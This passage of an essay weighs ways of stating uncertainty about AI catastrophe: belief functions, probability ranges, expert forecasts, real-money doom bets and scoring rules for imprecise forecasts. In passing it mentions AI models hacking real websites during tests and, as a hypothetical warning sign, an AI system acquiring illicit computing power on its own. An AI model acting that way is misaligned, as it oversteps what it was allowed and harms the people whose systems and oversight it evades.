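We can turn these numbers into probabilities by dividing each group's weight among its members in any proportions. The father could get any share of the 0.9, from none to all of it. Each possible division gives a probability distribution, and together these distributions form a credal set. Halpern's *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* states the general result that an event's Belief is always the lowest probability any distribution in the set gives it, and its Plausibility is the highest.

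A single belief function is therefore also a lower probability, and *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) likewise interprets Belief as a buying price. For a yes-or-no event, a triplet gives no more information than a range. The expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would buy the catastrophe ticket at 0.001 and sell it at 0.997.

Some ranges don't correspond to any belief function. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives the example of two events that each have a probability of exactly 1/2 but an unknown relationship. The two safeguards that each fail in exactly 10% of attacks have the same structure. Since each safeguard's failure rate is exact, no weight can go to a group that includes both attacks that safeguard stops and attacks it misses. So every weight has to go to a single combination, such as "both fail", and none is left to express ignorance about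 how often they fail together. Pearl thinks this sort of partial knowledge is common, because people often begin with isolated facts and haven't yet thought about how they are connected.

A belief function also records only bounds on events. It would therefore lose the developer's judgement that an incident is at least nine times as likely to stay contained as to become a catastrophe, just as the published table of ranges did.

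The two approaches can also give different results after new evidence. Suppose the investigators discover that the culprit is male. Kerkvliet and Meester's rule moves all the weight on the parents to the father, whose Belief rises from 0 to 0.9. If we instead update every distribution in the credal set, his probability ranges from 0 to 0.9. Kerkvliet and Meester prefer the first answer, but it seems too confident, because the father's probability reaches 0.9 only if the mother's was 0 before the discovery. If the parents had instead been equally likely, at 0.45 each, with the son at 0.1, ruling out the mother would leave the father at 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

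### Why combining breaks the link

The correspondence with ranges can fail once someone combines two belief functions. Eastwood and Yanushkevich (2020), in *Information Fusion on Belief Networks*, give a small example with two sources, each with the triplet [0.1, 0.1, 0.8]. As a range, each source allows any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.1735.

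Now suppose that the probability behind each source is 0.1, which both ranges allow. Combining those two probabilities in the same way gives

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 0.0122,

which is far below the supposed lower bound. Yager's rule doesn't repair this, since its Belief is 0.17. Anyone who took either figure as the lowest defensible probability of a catastrophe would be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

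These rules treat ignorance as if it had no effect on the balance of evidence, but someone who reads a triplet as a range has to allow that the missing 0.8 might all fall on one side.

Kerkvliet and Meester raise a deeper objection to Dempster's rule. They show that it gives the answer for two independent phenomena after we learn that both had the same outcome, such as two dice that landed on the same number. But two experts on AI risk are describing the same world. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) explains that if both are bounding the same unknown probability, we should keep only the distributions that both allow. If each expert gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the combined range is still 0.1 to 0.9.

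Supporters of belief functions therefore have to give something up. Kerkvliet and Meester drop Dempster's rule. In *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, Shafer (2010) keeps the rule but drops the idea that a person offers to bet at the stated odds. He instead treats the odds as a judgement that nobody who tries to exploit them will multiply the money they risk by a large factor. This interpretation can justify the rule, but readers can no longer infer from the odds what the expert would buy or sell.

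Pearl also asks why anyone would want to know how strongly the evidence *proves* a claim. An engineer deciding which part of a faulty circuit to replace needs to know the chance that a part has failed, not the chance that nothing else could explain the fault. The same complaint applies to AI, where a developer could have a Belief of almost zero in a catastrophe just because it has run few tests.

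Lohn concedes much of this. The brief warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability when experts conflict, that the combination rules can give "strange and varied outcomes", and that no rule is always best. Lohn also thinks experts might be less accurate when they state Belief and Plausibility, since they have had more practice with probabilities. The aim is to communicate uncertainty better, whether or not the numbers are more accurate. Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions offer a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but the next sentence of Pearl's abstract says that the available methods for combining evidence can't make use of this richness. Pearl seems about right on both points. An expert's triplet is worth publishing, but it is safer to publish one for each expert than to combine them.

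### Too unreliable for policy

Even a triplet requires experts to put numbers on their evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say they think such numbers have no basis for human extinction. They accept forecasting in principle, and agree that it may help companies and other private decision makers, but they object to governments using forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They argue that a government owes the public an explanation for such restrictions, and that a forecaster's number doesn't provide one.

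Forecasters could justify a probability by citing past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that the difference from insurance is a matter of degree, since no event has one correct comparison group.

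A good theory could make up for the missing cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can extrapolate to large ones and estimate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of the unknowns in AI, which are technical progress and how people govern it.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor note differs by orders of magnitude even among people who spent months trying to persuade each other. Averaging won't help if the forecasters share a bias, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Agreement wouldn't settle much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial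 intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to one survey question about extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas AI researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

A good record doesn't justify an unexplained forecast of a rare event. To show why, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ only for the rarest 1% of events, and only slightly for those. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan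 and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of such risks is "empirically undetectable".

This goes too far, because comparing total scores is an inefficient test. An evaluator could look only at the events to which the cautious forecaster gave a 1% chance. In the thought experiment, these events have an average probability of 0.5%, so about 10 out of 2,000 would happen instead of the 20 the forecaster expected, which is enough to raise strong suspicion. But for a forecast of one in a million, the evaluator would need millions of cases, and even then would not know whether skill at predicting those events carries over to AI.

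Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what happens to a number after a forecaster publishes it. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered a p(doom) of 15% optimistic, but they thought that figure was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

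The best published reply is Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), written while Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus. Hickman thinks the alternative to numbers is vague words such as "negligible", which people interpret very differently (Anthropic's grades have the same problem). Numbers also let us track how opinion changes. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They gave 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while press commentators disagreed widely.

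This shows that numbers can be useful for an unusual event, but wars are much less unusual than extinction, and the question resolved within months. Hickman's stronger point is that we can score forecasts on short-run questions about AI. Someone who is constantly surprised by AI progress probably has a poor model of where it leads.

Hickman also imagines two people who disagree about extinction. The first puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. The second starts at 10%, expects the attack, and would move only to 10.2% if it happened. Hickman uses the example to show how numbers reveal the structure of a disagreement. But the first person's numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of an attack that raises the risk to one in a thousand implies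 an overall risk of at least one in 100,000. Hickman seems not to have noticed. The mistake still supports using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the first person had only called the risk "negligible" and said an attack would make them "more concerned".

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is closer to giving a range than to giving no number. They want governments to adopt policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks which range they mean. A reader commenting on their essay asks why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. If the range runs from almost zero to 10%, a government that tests its policies only against the bottom of the range has in effect chosen a single low number, which helps opponents of regulation.

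Narayanan and Kapoor's grounds count against publishing "3%" as if it were a measurement. They don't show that every number is equally reasonable, and the complaint about Khan suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor don't think so either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how analysts without a precise probability can still ask what evidence would change the assessment and which measures work "across plausible conditions". To identify those measures, analysts need some view about which conditions are plausible, and a range of probabilities is one way to state it.

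### Evidence that fits both worldviews

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the problem to missing data and theory. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong argued that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would face it, because the data we do get can't be used to distinguish between rival worldviews.

The argument uses Bayes' rule in the form

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable one worldview made the evidence, divided by how probable the other made it. As an illustration, suppose that an alarming worldview implies a 50% chance of catastrophe and a calm one implies 1%. Someone who gives the alarming worldview a 90% chance of being right puts the risk at

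0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.451,

while someone who gives it 10% puts the risk at 0.059. If both worldviews predicted the history of AI so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and another year without a catastrophe leaves both people where they were.

Economists call a quantity partially identified when data can narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth is different, because new observations of its orbit move everyone toward the same figure. The LessWrong writer takes an example of rival worldviews from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, answered with a parable about a cult that welcomes an incoming asteroid.

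Averaging over the worldviews doesn't remove the disagreement, because people still have to choose the weights. One standard method gives more weight to simpler theories. But a theory that is simple to state in one worldview's terms can be very complicated in the other's, so each side finds that simplicity favours its own view. New evidence can also widen the disagreement. If a model finds a large number of security flaws, one side may see a dangerous ability and the other a useful tool for defenders.

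A commenter thought that this underrated ordinary evidence. People who argue about AI doom disagree about how algorithms, economies and governments work, and the commenter argued that an ideal reasoner could use the abundant information on these subjects to work out which side has the better model. The writer replied that even a large amount of data helps only if it is more probable under one worldview than under the other, and that two well-developed worldviews will both fit what has happened so far.

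The commenter has the stronger argument on one point. Supporters can nearly always adjust a worldview to fit events afterwards, but Bayes' rule counts how probable the worldview made those events beforehand. Small differences in those probabilities compound. If ten independent observations were each twice as probable under the alarming worldview, the odds in its favour would rise by a factor of 1,024, and both people in the illustration would end up at about 50%. The writer assumes a likelihood ratio close to 1 and uses Bostrom and Yudkowsky only as an illustration, without checking what either of their views predicted. But a developer that has to publish a statement this month can't use an ideal reasoner's answer, and the two sides do disagree about what many events show, such as Anthropic's models hacking real websites during tests.

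This argument supports a range more clearly than Narayanan and Kapoor's does. The writer holds that the evidence leaves P(doom) open only within limits, which depend on how far apart the worldviews are. In the illustration, someone who won't choose weights for the two worldviews has a range of 1% to 50%.

The writer does make a separate case for giving no number, which applies to events that nobody can ever confirm. One common definition of existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential. However bad things look at a given date, humanity might still recover later, so no finite record can show that the loss is permanent, and a bet on it might never pay out. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing an event with a date and a threshold, such as more than a million deaths before 2030. The writer also suggests that rival camps look for warning signs, such as an AI system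 that acquires $100 million of illicit computing power on its own, and agree in advance which way each sign should move their estimates.

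## Whether bets on catastrophe mean anything

A bet on more than a million deaths before 2030 has a clear settlement date, but it needs a winner who can collect and a loser who can pay. Defenders of single probabilities and defenders of sets both infer what people believe from the bets they would take. A large enough catastrophe can make that inference unreliable, even if the event is carefully defined.

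### Payoffs that nobody can collect

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if AI kills everyone. A buyer could never spend the winnings, so the ticket is worth nothing to them however likely extinction is. A seller keeps the price and never has to pay out, so they should sell at any price above zero. Someone who is 90% sure of extinction and someone who thinks it almost impossible would both refuse to buy at 0.001, and both would sell at that price. If their prices are read as probabilities, extinction has a lower and an upper probability of zero. This error would make a developer look good, since a low selling price is supposed to show confidence that its models are safe.

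Desirability theorists can answer that they count payoffs in utility, and a unit of utility has the same value in every state by definition. That keeps the definition consistent, but nobody can make the offer, because they couldn't deliver a unit of utility to someone who has died.

### What a dollar is worth afterwards

A catastrophe that kills a million people leaves billions who can still spend money, though a dollar may be worth more or less to them than before. Write k for the value of a dollar after the catastrophe, relative to a dollar without one. If someone gives the catastrophe a probability of p, the highest price c they would pay for the ticket satisfies

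p × k × (1 − c) = (1 − p) × c,

which rearranges to

c / (1 − c) = k × p / (1 − p).

The odds in the price are k times the odds the person believes in. Three people with very different beliefs can therefore all price the ticket at 0.01:

| Value of a dollar after the catastrophe (k) | Probability behind a price of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 0.1% |
| The same | 1% |
| A tenth as much | 9.2% |

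Watching more of their choices doesn't help. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that preferences alone do not fix one probability once the value of a payoff may depend on the state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the short version of the argument. Take someone who chooses by expected utility, with probability p(s) for each state and utility u for payoffs. Pick any other probabilities q(s) that give every state some chance. Then in each state

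p(s) × u = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u,

so a person with probabilities q, who values payoffs p(s)/q(s) times as much in state s, ranks every option in the same way. Both people satisfy all of Savage's conditions.

The probability inferred from a person's bets can depend on the currency. Suppose someone is indifferent between a dollar if E happens and a dollar if it doesn't, which suggests a probability of 1/2. If a dollar buys one euro when E happens and half a euro when it doesn't, the same person is indifferent between one euro if E happens and half a euro if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same whether or not E happens would infer a probability of 1/3.

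Savage's theorem gives a single probability only if we assume that payoffs have the same value in every state, and we can't test that assumption by observing people's choices. The assumption is probably false for a bet on a catastrophe, though it is harmless for a bet on tomorrow's weather.

### The developer's own stake

Even within one state, money is a poor measure of utility when the stakes are large. Miranda notes that the value of money is linear only for amounts that are small compared with a person's capital. A $100 bet easily meets this condition, but the value of the $100 still depends on k, because the catastrophe changes what a dollar is worth however small the bet. Scaling the price of a $100 bet up to the stakes of a release decision also requires assuming linearity again.

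A developer that has released a model already has a large bet on the model's safety. Selling catastrophe tickets adds to that bet, while buying them works as insurance. If a catastrophe would leave the developer with a tenth of its wealth, and it values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to its wealth, as economists commonly assume, then k is 10. The developer will pay about 0.01 for a ticket on a catastrophe to which it gives a probability of 0.1%. It will also refuse to sell the ticket for less, so a reader who takes this price as the developer's probability will overestimate that probability about tenfold.

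A developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has the opposite bias. Its creditors would get any winnings and bear any further losses, so k is close to 0 and the developer should sell tickets very cheaply.

The release itself is just as hard to interpret. With invented numbers, suppose a release earns the developer 10 if all goes well and costs it 100 if there is a catastrophe, because it has no more than that to lose. Everyone else loses another 9,900. The developer gains in expectation if the probability of a catastrophe is below

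10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9.1%.

If it had to bear the full loss of 10,000, the limit would be about 0.1%. So we can infer from its decision to release only that it puts the risk below 9.1%, which should not reassure anyone who would bear the rest of the loss.

A developer can also change the odds. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a catastrophe happens, and extra safety work would cut the chance of one from 2% to 1%. Selling tickets gives the developer a reason to do the work, so selling at 0.015 looks profitable. Buying tickets leaves it with less reason, so buying at 0.015 also looks profitable if we ignore everything else it cares about. Its buying price can then exceed its selling price, which normally signals a sure loss, even though it has judged each trade correctly on its own.

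Economists call this moral hazard and usually assume it away, but the economist Jacques Drèze thought it was the only way to solve the problem of state-dependent utility, since people who shift the odds to suit their payoffs reveal more than people who can't. Baccelli proves that influence over the odds can be enough to identify a person's beliefs, but only if every way of using it costs the same. More safety work takes more money and time, so the proof doesn't cover a developer.

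### Paying in lottery tickets

The value of money to a person isn't proportional to the amount, so Walley has gambles pay in lottery tickets instead. In a lottery with a million tickets and a single prize, each ticket adds one in a million to the holder's chance of winning. If the holder values chances of the prize by expected utility, 20,000 tickets are worth exactly 20,000 times as much as one. Gambles that pay in tickets therefore satisfy the rules on sums and scaling without any assumption about how people value money.

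This solves the problem of large stakes, at least up to the value of the prize, but not the problem of k. A ticket is worth a millionth of what the prize is worth in the state where the draw takes place. A holiday or a gold bar may be worth much less after a catastrophe, and after extinction there would be nobody to hold the draw.

Zaffalon and Miranda show how to represent prizes whose value depends on the state. They define gambles on state-prize pairs and prove that, when one prize is the worst, coherent sets of these gambles correspond exactly to coherent preferences among "horse lotteries", which offer a different lottery over prizes in each state. A developer could then value the gold bar highly in a normal year and hardly at all after a catastrophe. But the set combines probability and value, so if the developer will give up very little for a prize that it receives only after a catastrophe,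 readers can't tell whether it thinks the catastrophe unlikely or the prize useless.

### Paying in advance

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a real-money bet on whether non-aligned AI will end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan, who bet that it won't, paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start. If AI has not ended the world by that date, Yudkowsky or an heir owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. The world counts as not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can spend the money before any catastrophe, and Caplan is owed money only if the world survives.

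The terms look like even odds, but money paid back 13 years later is worth less than money now. If r is the yearly interest rate above inflation and T the number of years, the bet breaks even at an extinction probability of

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development: $250 now for $500 after inflation, also due in 2030. With less than four years to run, the same doubling implies very different odds (the last column rounds up to four years):

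| Interest rate above inflation | Break-even probability, 2017 bet | Break-even probability, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Below zero | 27% |

A figure below zero means that the pessimist gains from the bet even if certain that the world will survive.

Caplan sees the 2017 bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double in 13 years anyway. He would also have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since nobody would be left to collect. The odds therefore provide no information about AI in particular.

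The risk of default makes the odds even harder to interpret. At a real interest rate of 2%, a 10% chance that nobody pays Caplan back lowers the 2017 break-even figure from 35% to 28%. Default may also become more likely as the pessimist grows more worried, because someone who expects the world to end next year has little reason to save for a repayment. Collateral would protect the optimist, but a pessimist who had to lock up $200 to receive $100 would have no extra money to spend.

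An earlier bet with Colbourn shows how little one can infer about a bettor's probability of catastrophe from such terms. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 in return for €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or an heir is alive at the end of 2027. Assuming that investments would otherwise earn 5% a year, Grilo needed to recover only 60% of the repayment on average, so the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance of non-payment, for any reason, below 40%. Grilo's own estimate of extinction risk was about one in ten million a year, which over the period of the bet is roughly a million times lower than that threshold.

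Colbourn's side of the bet is just as hard to interpret. Commenters pointed out that an ordinary loan would be cheaper, and that a bank couldn't collect after extinction either. A pessimist who can borrow at 3% has no financial reason to accept a bet that costs more, even if they are certain of doom. Colbourn replied that bank loans were not available without a stable income, and that the main motive was to signal concern about AI. Yudkowsky wanted to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets, and said that their bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view.

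### Betting on something smaller

Bettors can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing an event that leaves everyone alive and solvent. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people including the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, and official statistics can settle it.

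Changes in the value of money still distort the bet, but much less than extinction does. If a dollar is worth half as much to people who have just become much richer, k is 0.5 and the true break-even probability is 33%.

The larger drawback is that explosive growth isn't a catastrophe. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on economic upheaval by 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects dramatic change but is undecided whether it will be good or bad. The bet doesn't distinguish good change from bad, and that distinction matters most to a reader worried about catastrophe.

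The developer with four gambles would face the same gap. It could place real bets on whether there will be a serious incident to test its range of 5% to 20%. But bets on incidents alone would not test its view of how often incidents escape containment, which is the larger source of its doubt about a catastrophe.

### Judgments without trades

Another option is to treat "desirable" as a judgment about a gamble rather than an offer to trade. Accepting f₂ then means the developer judges that the possible gain outweighs the possible loss, supposing that a unit counts the same in every state. The developer doesn't need a counterparty, and its wealth after a catastrophe is irrelevant.

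The developer can make some judgments without payoffs, such as whether a catastrophe this year is more or less likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of 1,000. The answer doesn't depend on what money would buy after a catastrophe, or on whether anyone would survive to spend it.

Consistency still matters on this reading. Someone who gives misalignment 2%, misuse 3% and "one or the other" 4% has contradicted themselves even if no opponent ever takes their money. But there is no longer an outside check on the probabilities people state. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, accepts that true probabilities would have to come from "unsubstantiated verbal reports". That is a loss for anyone who turned to betting because they distrusted what people say, but it is smaller than it sounds, because no available bet provides that check for extinction.

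### Weakening the rules

*Nonlinear Desirability Theory* (Miranda and Zaffalon, 2022) keeps real trades but gives up linear utility. Gambles pay in money or any other goods, and a *closure operator* replaces the rules on sums and scaling. A closure operator is any procedure for working out which gambles follow from the ones a person has accepted, provided it keeps the original gambles, never withdraws a conclusion when the person accepts more, and adds nothing new when applied again to its own results.

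Someone can then accept a bet at small stakes and refuse it at large ones. In one example, a person accepts a gamble that wins or loses 1, but would need to be paid 1 to take the same gamble at double the size. This is far more realistic for a company that could survive one loss but not two.

The weaker rules also imply much less. Here is what the developer's four gambles say about a catastrophe under three sets of rules, all of which require a person who accepts a gamble to accept anything that pays at least as much in every state:

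| Further rules | Lower probability of C | Upper probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Scaling | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scaling and sums | 0.00025 | 0.02 |

Without further rules, the four gambles say nothing about the catastrophe ticket.

Miranda and Zaffalon acknowledge that their theory loses its direct connection with probability and utility. In their treatment of the Allais paradox, prices don't depend on probability at all. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of more and a 1% chance of nothing, and also prefer a 10% chance of the larger sum to an 11% chance of a million. No expected-utility ranking allows both preferences. Miranda and Zaffalon reproduce them with three states and a price equal to 0.4 times the lowest payoff, plus 0.2 times the median, plus 0.4 times the highest. Under this rule, a ticket that pays 1 in just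 one state costs 0.4 whether that state has a probability of 1% or 89%, so the prices are useless as a guide to risk even though they are consistent by the theory's standards.

De Bock (2023), in *A Theory of Desirable Things*, goes further and replaces gambles with things of any kind, which can be "desirable" in any sense. In the running example, the things are pizzas, and a pizza is desirable if a friend called Arthur likes it. The theory needs only a list of things that are never desirable, a list of things that always are, and a closure operator for drawing inferences.

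In De Bock's framework, a developer's "things" could be comparisons, such as "a catastrophe is less likely than drawing the red ball", and "desirable" could mean that the developer holds the comparison to be true. If the developer also thinks that drawing the red ball is less likely than a contained incident, it follows by transitivity that a catastrophe is less likely than a contained incident. The framework can also express the belief that at least one of two statements is true when the developer doesn't know which. None of this requires money, utility or survivors. But a price requires subtracting an amount from a gamble, and an amount such as 0.02 can't be subtracted from a comparison. To get a numerical range back, the developer has to add structure, such as a series of urns with known proportions of red balls.

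### Whether sets suffer more than single numbers

Baccelli argues that expected utility with a single probability is more exposed to state-dependent utility than its rivals. Someone who applies maximin to a set of probabilities evaluates different options with different members of the set. To explain the same choices with other probabilities, an observer might have to let the value of money vary between options as well as between states. If we rule out variation between options, and the set is varied enough, the choices determine the set uniquely.

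This advantage comes from the maximin rule, and a set of desirable gambles doesn't share it. Suppose a gamble pays a in a catastrophe and b otherwise, and someone accepts it when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > 0

for every p in their range. Now let money be worth k times as much after a catastrophe, and divide the odds of each p by k. The expected value of every gamble changes in size, but never from positive to negative or back, so the person accepts exactly the same gambles. The developer's prices of 0.00025 and 0.02 could therefore stand for a range of 0.025% to 2%, or, if money afterwards is worth a tenth as much, for one of about 0.25% to 17%.

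The problem with prices affects both approaches equally, but it weakens the case for a single number more. Savage's theorem was supposed to show that people who choose consistently act as if they had a single probability. If we know only that someone prices the ticket at 0.01 and that k lies between 0.1 and 10, we can infer only that their probability is between 0.1% and 9.2%, so we need a range to describe even someone who has a single number in mind.

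Refusals to bet cause more trouble for sets than for single probabilities. The gap between a developer's buying and selling prices can come from thin evidence, as defenders of sets hold, but also from distrust of the other party or from the developer's existing exposure. Baccelli adds that a set inferred from choices seems to mix beliefs with dislike of uncertainty. A range inferred from a developer's trades could therefore greatly overstate its doubt. The developer can avoid this confusion by publishing its gambles as judgments, with payoffs that count the same in every state, but readers then have to take its word for them.

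## Whether a reported range keeps the reporter honest

An employer can encourage a weather forecaster to report a single probability of rain, such as 10%, honestly by paying according to results, with a formula that makes the honest report the most profitable one. Several theorems rule out an equivalent formula for ranges, and all the ways around those theorems have drawbacks.

### How a score makes honesty pay

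Bets are a poor way to draw out an honest price if the other side knows more. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider an opponent who already knows whether the event will happen and always takes the winning side. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an incident is 0.1 and has to trade a ticket that pays 1 at a single price c. The forecaster loses 1 − c if there is an incident and c if there isn't, so the expected loss is

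0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × c = 0.1 + 0.8c.

This is lowest at c = 0, so the forecaster says 0, and so would someone who believes 0.4. If the rules allow two prices, the safe choice is to buy only at 0 and sell only at 1, which gives vacuous bounds. A company that let its own engineers trade against its published prices could easily face this problem.

De Finetti's answer was to remove the opponent and charge the forecaster a penalty. Under the Brier score, a report of q costs (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The forecaster who believes 0.1 expects to pay

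0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q² = 0.09 + (q − 0.1)².

The penalty is lower when q is exactly 0.1 than for any other report, which makes the score strictly proper. If the score were merely proper, another report could have the same penalty, and the forecaster could give it without losing anything.

### Why ranges have no equivalent

Suppose someone adds the report "0 to 1" to the Brier score, for people who know nothing about the event. Such a person's set contains every probability from 0 to 1. For honesty to be a safe policy, "0 to 1" must do at least as well as any other report under each of those probabilities. If the probability is 0, a report of 0 receives no penalty, so "0 to 1" must receive no penalty when the event doesn't happen. By the same reasoning with a probability of 1, it must receive no penalty when the event does happen. A forecaster who believes 0.1 will therefore report "0 to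 1" instead, which lowers their expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.

No other score avoids this. Write L(R, p) for the expected penalty of report R under probability p, and V for the vacuous range. Honesty for the person who knows nothing requires

L(V, p) ≤ L(p, p) for every p,

while strict honesty for a person who believes p requires

L(p, p) < L(V, p).

These contradict each other. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves this, and also proves that if honesty only has to be no worse than the alternatives, the score must give every report the same penalty.

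A defender of ranges can object that the first condition asks too much, because someone who knows nothing may be undecided about what to report and needn't find the honest report best under every probability. But the problem remains without that condition. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a version of the Brier score for lower and upper forecasts in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), and in 2012 they proved that no continuous score that gives a single number can be strictly proper for such forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalize the proof in *Scoring imprecise credences*.

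A range has two ends that can move separately, and it is scored with two penalties, one for each outcome. If no report does at least as well as another under both outcomes, a lower penalty under one outcome must come with a higher penalty under the other, so all the pairs of penalties lie along a single descending curve. If the penalties also change gradually as the ends move, at least two different ranges must receive identical penalties, because ranges vary in two dimensions and the curve has only one.

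Allowing the score to jump helps little, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that it would have to jump almost everywhere. Infinite penalties don't help either. The result also covers Dempster-Shafer functions, so an expert who reports Lohn's triplets would be no easier to keep honest.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strictness and let other reports tie with the honest one. They prove that, under a few mild conditions, every scoring rule of this kind scores a range exactly as it scores one number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, "0 to 1" gets the same score as 0.5, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer either.

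Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar result with a short argument. As a single probability for heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads rises continuously from the worst possible to the best, so at some point it must equal the accuracy of any given range. If the two then differed in accuracy on tails, one would be more accurate than the other on tails and equally accurate on heads. Schoenfield assumes that no coherent state of belief is beaten in this way, so the two must be equally accurate however the coin lands. Schoenfield concludes that caring about accuracy can't require anyone to hold a range.

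Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this but don't think it should trouble defenders of ranges, whose case depends on the quality of the evidence. That is a fair reply to a philosopher, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to pay developers for honest ranges.

### Drawing lots after the report

Singh and colleagues found a way around the theorem by bringing in the person who will use the forecast. Their scheme has five steps:

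1. The decision-maker announces that it will turn the range into one probability by weighting the two ends, and that it will draw the weight at random.
2. The forecaster reports a range from l to u.
3. The decision-maker draws a weight w between 0 and 1, which gives a probability of (1 − w) × l + w × u.
4. It takes the best action for that probability.
5. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster receives a share of what the action turned out to be worth, plus any fixed fee.

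The lottery is needed because a forecaster who knew the weight in advance could exploit it. With a weight of one half, only the midpoint would matter. Singh and colleagues simulated a forecaster whose true range is 0.4 to 0.6, using squared error for the value of the decision. On that measure, these are the extra penalties the forecaster expects from each report:

| Report | Weight fixed at one half | Weight drawn evenly from 0 to 1 |
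|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 (honest) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0033 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | 0.0033 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.0533 |

The second column depends on how the forecaster values the payment. For each weight that might come up, the forecaster applies it to their own range and judges the payment by the resulting probability. Any reported range that gives the same probability is equally good for that weight, and best, but only the forecaster's true range does so for every weight.

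The scheme's weak point is that it works only for forecasters who accept the drawn weight as the right way to settle their own indecision. A forecaster who judges the payment by any one fixed probability will prefer reporting 0.5 to reporting the honest range. A report of 0.5 loses 0.25 whether or not the event happens, while the honest report loses 0.2533 on average in either case, because the lottery adds noise to the action. Schervish and colleagues make the general point that under a strictly proper score, a randomized forecast always has a rival that does better whatever the outcome. Hiding the range would therefore reduce the forecaster's average loss by 0.0033 whether or not the event happens, and anyone persuaded by Elga's two bets will think the forecaster should hide it.

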